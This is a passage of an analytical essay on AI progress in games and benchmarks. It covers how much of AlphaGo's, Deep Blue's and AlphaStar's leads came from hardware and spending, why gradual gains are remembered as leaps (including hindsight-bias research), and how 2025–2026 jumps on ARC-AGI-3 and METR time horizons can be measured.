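*TStarBot-X* (2020) reports the strongest later result against people. Its bot won 11 of 12 games against invited Grandmaster players, who connected remotely, and every game was Zerg against Zerg. The player who won a game said the bot was "not good at multitasking", much the same weakness Korzekwa had seen in the camera version of AlphaStar. Twelve games under these conditions can't show whether the bot was better than AlphaStar.

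Later research has mostly addressed other questions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) tests how well bots can learn from recorded games alone. It rates them by Elo against seven fixed computer opponents, because testing against a wide range of people would be most informative but also most difficult. Those ratings can't be added to the ladder record. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 understood the basics but had trouble with details such as which buildings unlock which units. It lists a result of 0/10 against a Grandmaster rated 5,001, which presumably means the language model won none of the games. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones could do.

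AlphaStar remains the standard example. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) credits it with "defeating professional human players in *StarCraft II* tournaments" and then gives the 99.8% figure, merging the private test matches of 2018 with the later ladder result.

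## How much of each jump came from more hardware and money

A program can beat the trend because its methods are better or because its makers spent more on it. Other programmers can copy better methods to improve their own programs on the computers they already have. Heavy spending may only bring a result forward by a few years, and progress slows again unless the spending keeps growing. To separate the two, we need to know how strong the program would have been on its rivals' hardware.

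OpenAI calls a reduction in the *compute*, or amount of calculation, needed to train a system to a given ability *algorithmic efficiency*. With games, researchers can also make the reverse measurement by keeping the method fixed and changing the compute.

### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

Silver and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaGo. One ran on a single machine with 48 processors and eight graphics chips, which suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. The other, which played Fan Hui, used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips across multiple computers, one of which ran the main search and sent positions to the others for evaluation.

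The larger version won 77% of its games against the smaller one, which corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points, with an error range of about 150 to 260. The published ratings, which draw on more games, put the gap at 250 points. By Silver and colleagues' conversion, that means more than 20 times the hardware improved play by roughly one amateur dan.

They also measured several configurations at two seconds a move:

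| Processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

A second graphics chip added 557 rating points, but going from four to eight added only 40. The first gain is probably so large because 40 search threads had been sharing one chip. The largest version had 60% more hardware than the next largest and rated 28 points higher. The version with 64 graphics chips may look weak because it ran only 12 search threads.

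One grade still made a 5–0 win over Fan Hui much more likely. The single-machine version had almost the same rating as Fan Hui, so its chance of winning 5–0 would have been about 2%, compared with about 31% for the larger version. These figures are rough because the ratings come from fast games and the match allowed much more time per move.

### What the other Go programs had

Silver and colleagues ran each rival program on the best hardware it supported. Crazy Stone used 32 processors and Zen used eight, and neither used graphics chips. The single-machine version of AlphaGo was 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, and the multi-machine version was 1,211 ahead. The extra machines therefore added 250 points, about a fifth of the multi-machine version's lead.

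Hardware can't plausibly explain most of the rest. In 2008 tests of the program MoGo, which Grace describes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, each doubling of computing power added around 100 points, with smaller gains at higher levels. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed a machine nearly 800 times as powerful to gain 961 points. AlphaGo's single machine had 50% more processors than Crazy Stone's, plus eight graphics chips.

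Silver and colleagues also switched off AlphaGo's neural networks, leaving it to judge positions by playing games out to the end, as older programs did. Its rating on the same machine fell from 2,890 to 1,457, below Crazy Stone's 1,929. But the networks needed the graphics chips to run quickly enough, so we can't cleanly divide the 1,433-point drop between method and hardware.

The hardware used in matches also leaves out the computing used in training. AlphaGo's designers used 50 graphics chips for about three weeks to train the first policy network, a day to improve it through self-play and a week to train the value network. That adds up to about four years on a single chip, not counting the time needed to generate the value network's 30 million self-play training games.

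DeepMind also had more people. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, while individuals or pairs wrote Zen and Crazy Stone, and university groups wrote Fuego and MoGo. The match hardware may have been the easiest part to copy. Wedd wrote on computer-go.info in February 2016 that an individual could by then hire a thousand processors for two hours, or borrow them from an employer for a weekend. A hobbyist would have found it much harder to arrange a full-time research team and weeks of training.

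Heavy spending on hardware did not always produce a lead. Four months after MoGo won on a supercomputer in August 2008, Crazy Stone got a slightly better result on an eight-core computer.

### Where the spending went next

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui drew about 40 kilowatts, and the stronger version that beat Lee drew about 10, according to *Doing more with more*, a presentation on large-scale reinforcement learning. The later version ran on 48 *tensor processing units* (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. They do more calculation per watt, so lower power doesn't necessarily mean less compute. Accounts of the hardware used against Lee differ, and some add 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips to the 48 TPUs.

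AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, are well above the trend in estimates of the compute used to train AI systems. Leaving them out hardly changes the typical growth rate across all systems, but it makes a trend line through the record-setting systems fit much better and greatly narrows the uncertainty about how fast those records were growing. Revised estimates could move either program closer to the trend.

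These two programs are therefore poor evidence of what better methods could do at constant cost. AlphaGo Zero removed the need for human games, a real advance in method, but it also used an exceptional amount of compute.

### Old chess programs on new computers

Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, reported that two strong chess players had attributed all the real progress in chess programs over the previous decade to faster computers. We can test this claim by running an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one.

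*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how well a modern chess program would play on older computers. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine, ran 10,000 matches against slower versions of it and older programs, and matched the speeds to those of past computers. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue won with 480 special-purpose chips. Better methods had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. The result is an extrapolation, since Hippke didn't use the old machines and kept the memory at a modern size.

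In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried the opposite experiment, first matching Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was much weaker but not by how much.

A second attempt compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, the best processor for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast. That eightfold speedup raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. This was half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, but only 30% of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers had measured by playing versions against each other.

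Measuring in compute instead of ratings gives a similar split. Hardware improved by three doublings and programming was worth another five, so hardware accounts for three-eighths of the total. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ in longer ones.

Grace had also concluded that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in both chess and Go, but called the chess estimates "very noisy". Programmers' rule of thumb was that doubling a processor's speed added 60 points and doubling the number of processors added 40. If computers double in power every two years, hardware would account for 20 to 30 of the 50 points that chess programs were gaining each year.

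### Why another study gives hardware more credit

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the strength and computing power of different programs, rather than testing one program on different hardware. Their data covered 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 observations of Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in playing strength in chess and 49% in Go.

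Computers and methods improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to playing strength and computing power also picks up much of the improvement in methods. The 88% therefore doesn't mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments, which show that extra computing power improves performance. But those experiments don't show that hardware caused everything that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues accept part of this point, since they say their result implicitly includes the changes in method needed to use the extra power.

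In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) held the method almost constant while varying the compute. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, and Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

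Jones compared this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the other wins two-thirds of the time. Hex programs may similarly be searching a pool of strategies that grows with their compute, though Jones says the resemblance could be a coincidence.

The best results rose smoothly, without the sudden spike in strength that Jones had thought might come when a network discovered some key idea. A player trained with ten times as much compute could use about one-fifteenth as much during a game without getting weaker. Comparing only match hardware can therefore make a heavily trained program look more efficient than it is.

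Jones warned that the smooth pattern might be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. All three games are much simpler than full-sized Go, so we can't infer from them whether AlphaGo's strength rose smoothly during its development at DeepMind.

The table converts the main results into the gain from doubling the compute.

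| Source | What changed | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Processor speed or number, chess | 40–60 |
| Grace | Compute for the same Go program | About 100, then less |
| Hippke | Compute for Stockfish 3 | 63 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Chess programs and their computers, 1957–2019 | 73 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Go programs and their computers, since 1990 | 74 |
| Silver and colleagues | AlphaGo's machines, from 8 to 176 graphics chips | About 55 |
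| Jones | Training compute, Hex | About 150 |

The Go figure from Thompson and colleagues uses ratings converted from Go ranks, so we shouldn't apply it directly to the ratings in the AlphaGo paper. The Hex figure concerns training, not play. The chess results agree fairly well, even though one set comes from comparing different programs and the others from changing the hardware. The studies differ more on how much of the progress to credit to better methods than on how much a faster computer helps.

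### Deep Blue as a bought lead

Spending explains Deep Blue's jump better than AlphaGo's. Deep Blue was an estimated 520 points or slightly more above the best program on the Swedish list. Its team had expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, and Thompson and colleagues found 242. At those rates, a 520-point gain would require a machine 150 to 400 times as fast as a home computer. Deep Blue's 480 chess chips make that speed plausible, so hardware may account for the entire lead.

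Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of leading chess systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. IBM paid for a result that ordinary computers did not reach until 2006. In Go, costs peaked with MoGo's supercomputer in 2008 and again with AlphaGo in 2016.

### Would an adjusted trend have predicted AlphaGo?

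If we plot Go strength against computing power instead of time, AlphaGo may no longer look like a jump. Someone who thinks progress is steady could then argue that the trend held and that DeepMind got further along it by using more computing power.

We can try the forecast with figures available in 2015. AlphaGo's 1,202 processors were slightly more than five doublings of Crazy Stone's 32. At MoGo's 100 points per doubling, the older programs would have gained about 520 points, or a little over two dan. At the 55 points per doubling that AlphaGo got from its extra machines, they would have gained just over one dan, though nobody outside DeepMind had that figure in 2015. Starting from 5½ dan, the adjusted trend gives a program between 6¾ and 7¾ dan, strong enough to challenge Fan Hui but not to beat Lee Sedol, a 9 dan.

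The argument therefore works reasonably well for the first match but fails for the second. Its success on the first is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the graphics chips and neural networks that made AlphaGo so strong.

The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted is no better as a forecast. Go programs typically fell about 400 points above or below it, so a prediction for a single program would have a margin of error of nearly 800 points. At the 84 points a year they found for Go, that is more than nine years in either direction. With that much error, the line is consistent with AlphaGo, but it would also have been consistent with another decade of losses to professionals. The researchers also published it six years after the match, apparently using data that included AlphaGo.

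A more basic objection is that no forecaster in the dated record made this prediction. Feng-hsiung Hsu's correct 2007 forecast came closest, but it relied on a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo at roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, a crude count that assumes every modern chip contained 16 processors.

A forecaster who uses an adjusted trend must also predict the spending. Outsiders knew that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, but they didn't know how many researchers and chips it would put into Go. Wedd dated large companies' support for Go programs to early 2016, "and probably earlier but privately". Even someone who knew exactly how strength depended on compute would have been surprised if they had expected computer Go to remain a hobbyists' field.

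For outside observers, a sudden rise in spending counts as a jump in its own right. Without the extra machines, the October 2015 AlphaGo was about one stone weaker, which cuts its lead over the slow post-2012 trend from about five years to one. The one-year lead is the better guide to how much the methods had improved, although it still includes the effect of spending on training. The five-year lead better shows how early a machine would beat a professional, since Fan Hui lost to the version with 1,202 processors.

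## Why a measured rise is remembered as a leap

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was one to two and a half years ahead of the long-run trend in Go. Deep Blue was about two years ahead of the machines before it, and AlphaZero was about one year ahead of other chess programs. People remember all three as leaps. At least five things can make a modest gain look like a leap, and each leaves a sign in accounts of the event. Such a sign doesn't prove that there was no leap, because people can exaggerate a real one too.

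### The winner can change when the strength barely does

A program that starts 200 Elo points below the world champion and gains a steady 50 points a year would be 200 points above after eight years. The table shows its expected score per game and its chance of winning a best-of-five match, assuming no draws.

| Year | Rating compared with the champion's | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a best-of-five match |
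|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 below | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 below | 36% | 25% |
| 4 | Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 100 above | 64% | 75% |
| 8 | 200 above | 76% | 91% |

The program improves at the same rate throughout, but it goes from a long shot to a strong favourite. Longer matches make the change more abrupt because luck matters less. In a best-of-25 match, the program would have a 7% chance of winning when it was 100 points behind and a 93% chance four years later, when it was 100 points ahead.

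The program is also likely to win its first match against the champion while its rating is still lower. If they played one best-of-five match a year, the chance of this would be 64%. People would probably remember that win as the moment when machines overtook humans.

Deep Blue needed only a point and a half more than it scored in its clear defeat by Kasparov in 1996 to win what IBM calls a resounding victory. An account that reports who won but leaves out the margin and the previous result may make a similarly small gain look like a leap.

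### Champions and good amateurs are close together

The best chess machine of 1957 was rated perhaps 800, and the leader on the Swedish list was rated 3,586 at the end of 2023. If a good amateur is rated 2,000, the gap between that amateur and Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882 is less than a third of the machines' climb. The gap looks enormous to people because the amateur could expect to score less than 1% against Carlsen.

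A program that improves steadily will spend decades losing to good amateurs and then pass everyone quite quickly. Programs on ordinary computers took about 31 years to reach a rating of 2,000, if the rough figure for 1957 is right, and less than 18 more years to pass the best human rating.

Go programs gained about 20 stones on Nick Wedd's scale between Goliath's win in 1991 and AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. Only the last 3½ of those stones separated the best program before AlphaGo from a top professional.

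The range of human skill can be wide, as it is in StarCraft II. After training only to imitate human games, AlphaStar was already better than 84% of players, but it was still about 2,350 rating points below the final version. The ratings of the top sixth of players span a very wide range, so AlphaStar's rise through that range was a large gain.

Accounts that depend on this effect tend to use labels instead of numbers. "From amateur to world champion" could describe a gain of 400 Elo points or 1,500, and we can't tell whether the gain was fast until someone measures both levels on the same scale.

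### Outsiders see months of work at once

A lab may improve its program every week but publish only once a year. If the program gains 25 points a month, outsiders see a 300-point gain all at once. That is a five-year discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula if the public trend was 50 points a year. The lab's researchers would have seen fast but steady progress.

When a system improves out of public view, its public record does show a sudden jump, and that jump matters to anyone who has to react to the result. But it is weak evidence that one sudden idea produced the gain. The best-known example is AlphaGo, which improved unseen in the months between its two matches. The public learned of AlphaStar's wins over two professionals in much the same way.

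By version 11, the volunteers who develop Stockfish in the open had added more rating points than AlphaZero's lead. Few people outside computer chess describe that as a breakthrough, probably because the gain came in many small steps that anyone could follow.

A reader can look for a jump in the record on a publication date, with no results from the same team in the months before.

### One match replaces the rest of the record

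The largest jump on the Swedish chess list came in 2008, when Rybka took a large lead. Major matches between people and computers had ended two years earlier, so the public had no event to remember. By contrast, AlphaGo's match against Lee made the front page of The New York Times (Curran, Sun and Hong, 2020).

People also read too much into single games. After the second game of the 1997 match, the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that Deep Blue had won "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." The blog post *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the column alongside similar reactions to AlphaGo. Kasparov also saw a sign of human intelligence in an illogical sacrifice by the machine. According to the magazine Distillations, the Deep Blue engineer Murray Campbell revealed long afterwards that a glitch had caused the sacrifice. The program had failed to settle on a best move, and a safeguard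 had made it play a move anyway.

When an account gives only one date, one opponent and one score, we should look for a second result. For example, AlphaStar's 5–0 wins seem different once we know that its later ladder ratings were all below that of TLO, one of the players it had beaten.

### Forecasts lose their hedges

Big Think's summary changed Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" to "at least 10 years", and a 2026 textbook still has the stronger version. DeepMind's project page similarly has "experts" where Demis Hassabis writes "many experts".

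These writers may all have been honest. A writer can drop the "maybe" while shortening a sentence, and anyone who copies the shorter version would have to go back to the source to restore it. If one retelling in five drops the hedge, the hedge has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five retellings. Details of the event can disappear in the same way, as they did in the press reports of a "2027" forecast for Go.

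A forecast without a name or a date has usually been retold several times. The earliest wording we can find is nearly always the most cautious, and it is often about a slightly different event.

### Who gains from a leap

Companies also have a reason to present a result as new, which gives them little reason to mention how fast their competitors were already improving. *Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares the narratives about the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches and concludes that AI companies combine familiar story patterns, gaming and spectacle to promote their products as new. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a "transparent and un-humanlike" form of AI with which people could cooperate. The study examines these narratives, so it can't show how much of them the public believed or remembered.

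Later writers can make an advance look larger by playing down what came before it. Krauthammer praised Deep Blue's creativity in 1997, but the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*, a retrospective on Go and deep learning, takes Deep Blue's brute-force search as a sign that grandmaster chess needs little intelligence. It also describes the older approach to AI as "running out of steam by the 1990s". Deep Blue's playing strength hasn't changed, but treating the machine as part of a dead end makes AlphaGo look like a fresh start.

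The museum's account has some basis because the two machines' methods did differ. But we can't tell from a change of method whether playing strength departed from its trend. Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly criticize the standard histories of AI and argue that research on media and communication can add to them.

### Why hindsight should shrink a leap

All of these influences make a result seem more sudden. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened, should have the opposite effect. People who gave AlphaGo little chance should later remember giving it more, and its victory should gradually seem less surprising.

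The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of its probability in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group heard nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups each heard that a different outcome had happened, so three of the four reports were false.

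Students who heard that the British had won gave that outcome a probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those who weren't told the result. Across the events, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher on average than students who really didn't know. Another 94 had to guess how uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Asking people to ignore what they knew therefore made little difference.

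A related study more closely resembles the forecasts about games. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

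Hindsight bias is usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events, so the effect on memories of a match may be smaller than their average.

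Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and failures in 2024 and 2025. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) also reproduced hindsight bias with both standard experimental designs in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. The bias is probably real, but too small to make a shocking result seem expected.

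### When surprise survives

Strong surprise may even reverse the bias. *I could never have expected it to happen* (Mazursky and Ofir, 1990) reported that people who experienced something unexpected might later underestimate how likely they had thought it was. *We don't expect it happened* (Mark and Mellor) objected that the supposed reversal was in ratings of a product's quality. *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?* (Mazursky and Ofir, 1996) defended the original interpretation.

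A year later, *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky, 1997) described three more experiments. Mildly or moderately surprising outcomes produced the usual bias, while highly surprising ones reversed it. Ofir and Mazursky argued that surprise makes people notice how far the outcome is from what they knew, which keeps them from absorbing it unknowingly.

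Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe two later experiments with similar results. Calvillo and Gomes showed people animations of traffic and asked them to stop each one when they were certain that a crash was coming. Others watched each animation to the end, then estimated when someone who hadn't seen it would stop it. They thought this person would see a moderately surprising crash coming sooner than they themselves did, and a highly surprising one later. Unsurprising crashes produced no bias.

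Yopchick and Kim had people read about a fictional battle and told them who had won. If the description also mentioned an advantage that the winner had, such as better discipline, people overestimated how predictable the result had been. If the side with better discipline lost, the bias reversed. Writers often present AlphaGo's victory like this second case. They first explain how hard Go is for a computer, which gives readers a reason to expect the human to win, and then report that the machine won.

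The evidence is mixed. Fischhoff found that unlikely outcomes affected people's judgements more than likely ones did. In *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, Ash (2006) had 133 students read about a tennis match or an ancient battle, judge who would win and then learn the result. Some then read arguments that favoured the loser, which made the result more surprising. When the students tried to recall their original judgements a week later, this group showed the largest hindsight bias.

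The difference may depend on whether people find an explanation. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, reports four experiments that support this idea. A surprising outcome makes people look for a reason. If they find one, the outcome starts to seem predictable, but if they can't, they stay surprised and show little bias. Müller and Stahlberg (2007), in *The role of surprise in hindsight bias*, propose a model in which surprise works in three ways. People use the feeling to judge how far their prediction was from the outcome. Surprise also makes them search for an explanation, and it biases that search towards memories that fit the surprise. The model is a theory of how the reversal could happen and adds no experimental evidence that it does.

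If Pezzo is right, people should remember the same match differently depending on whether they could explain the result. Go programmers who read DeepMind's paper had a clear explanation and might come to feel that neural networks were bound to work. Someone who saw only the result might still think of it as a complete surprise.

One person can also make both errors. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and inevitable after learning them, but remembered their own expectations as closer to what happened than they had been. An AI researcher could similarly say that nobody saw AlphaGo coming and remember having been more optimistic than most.

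Pride matters too. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, suggest that people who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Beaten players and mistaken forecasters have the same motive, although David Levy admitted to being wrong about Go. People may also be more surprised when a confident prediction fails, an idea that *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* tests. Lee expected to win easily, and the story that spread was closer to his experience than to that of the forecasters on Metaculus, who already thought AlphaGo was the favourite.

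None of these experiments was about game AI, so we are only inferring that they apply to it. Korzekwa's survey about AlphaStar can't test this inference, because it collected people's expectations only after the result. A proper test would be to have forecasters who left dated predictions, such as the 131 people on Metaculus, recall them without looking, and then compare their answers with the record.

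### Drawing the curve afterwards

Someone who realizes that a breakthrough story is misleading can easily make the opposite mistake. They plot the ratings, find that the famous result lies near a smooth curve and conclude that anyone could have predicted it.

A trend line drawn in hindsight can make a result look more predictable than it was, because the line includes the result. In Go, if we draw a straight line from HandTalk's win in 1997 to AlphaGo's win over Lee in 2016, Zen's record from 2012 falls only about half a stone below it, and AlphaGo looks like the next step in nineteen years of steady progress. A forecaster in 2015 didn't have AlphaGo's win over Lee to draw that line, and had to choose between the long-run pace, which put a program at Lee's level in 2017, and shorter trends, which gave 2014 or about 2025.

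We know that the long-run pace gave the best date only because we know when AlphaGo won. Forecasters had reasons to prefer the long-run pace beforehand, but they could also reasonably have given more weight to recent years. A result can therefore be close to the trend without having been easy to foresee.

Knowing the outcome also changes which evidence seems important. Fischhoff's students rated each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who heard that the British had won rated it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who heard that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

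In hindsight, the move-predicting networks of December 2014 look like an obvious sign that programs would soon beat the best Go players. At the time, there was plenty of evidence against this, since programs were still stuck at four handicap stones. Even the reader who suggested deep neural networks in May 2014 expected them to play worse than existing programs.

This mistake makes later forecasts worse. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". A forecaster who believes AlphaGo was predictable will probably be too confident about the next result and give a single date when a ten-year range would be more honest.

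Roese and Vohs recommend countering hindsight bias by explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one study they describe, doctors who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less of the bias than doctors who didn't. Two or three alternatives work best, because people who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable. In AlphaGo's case, Hassabis might not have chosen to work on Go, or the networks might have predicted human moves well without learning to judge who was winning.

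## Checking the capability jumps of 2025 and 2026

People have had little time to misremember the AI results of 2025 and 2026, but these results are harder to measure than playing strength. To check them, we still need the claim, any earlier forecasts, a series of results, the size of the jump and some idea of what the developers spent.

### A test score that rose from under 1% to 79%

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives these figures in two posts from that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is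 the New Bazooka*.

The gain was clearly large, but a percentage can't show how large. If we treat the test as an opponent and apply the Elo formula, going from 1% to 79% is a gain of about 1,030 points. If the best model in March really scored 0.1%, the gain was about 1,430. A model about to solve its first environment and one nowhere near doing so can both score close to zero. Models may therefore have been getting closer for years without raising the score, so there is no earlier trend to put into the discontinuity formula.

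The setup also affects scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 percentage points higher than on the standard setup. That difference is more than three times the gap between the two companies' models.

ARC-AGI-3 is only eight months old, so there has been little time to make dated forecasts about it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from early 2025, shows how to make them for other tests. The researchers used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, and then used the rating to predict its test scores. They made separate forecasts for models with basic tools and prompts and for models with carefully optimised ones, which allows for the kind of gap that GPT-6.2 Astra showed. But the method needs a few scores above zero to link a test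 to the ratings, and ARC-AGI-3 had hardly any in March.

### Can the metric create the jump?

Researchers had already argued about sudden rises in test scores. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models "emergent" if small models do no better than chance at a task, but performance rises well above chance once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this definition.

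Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model's chance of completing the task is its chance of getting one step right, raised to the 50th power.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
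| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.63% | 73% |
| 0.31% | 86% |

The error rate halves from each row to the next, so the model improves steadily by that measure, but its score climbs from almost nothing to 73% in four halvings. If the researchers had counted correct steps instead, the score would have risen gradually from 90% to 99.4%, with no noticeable jump.

The table shows that a rise like the one in 2026 doesn't require a sudden change inside the models, although it doesn't represent how ARC-AGI-3 works. The progress would still be fast, since halving the number of mistakes four times in eight months would leave one-sixteenth as many.

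Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that changing the metric doesn't always remove a jump in capability. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and tracked each one's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On eight of their 12 sets of tasks, performance improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems, models were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on the exam questions remained even when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can change smoothly.

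Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise once the loss had passed the threshold, but the rise was gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly and at the same time. This is better evidence of a real reorganisation, though only in small models.

The right metric also depends on what someone wants to know. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is also about whether a metric reflects mastery of the task, not only whether it is continuous. A program that is 95% correct and won't run is no use to someone who needs a finished one. For that person, the jump in completed tasks is real even if the error rate fell smoothly. The error rate is more useful to a forecaster because it starts to move earlier.

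### How METR measures time horizons

A rating without a ceiling avoids part of this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors first attempt each task, and the average time of those who succeed becomes its length. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

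P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This is the Elo formula in another form, with tasks as the opponents and the logarithm of the time they take a person as their rating.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, and a model usually finishes them several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. A model is also more likely to solve some two-hour tasks than others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

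METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed some faulty ones. That revision alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, without any change in the models.

Even people who followed the series closely were too cautious. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* describes how Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised a month-old forecast in early 2026. The longest horizon had risen from about five hours to 12 in ten weeks. At the 2019–2025 average of 212 days per doubling, that rise would have taken about nine months, so it came about six and a half months early, or only two months early if the doubling time is taken to be 3.5 months.

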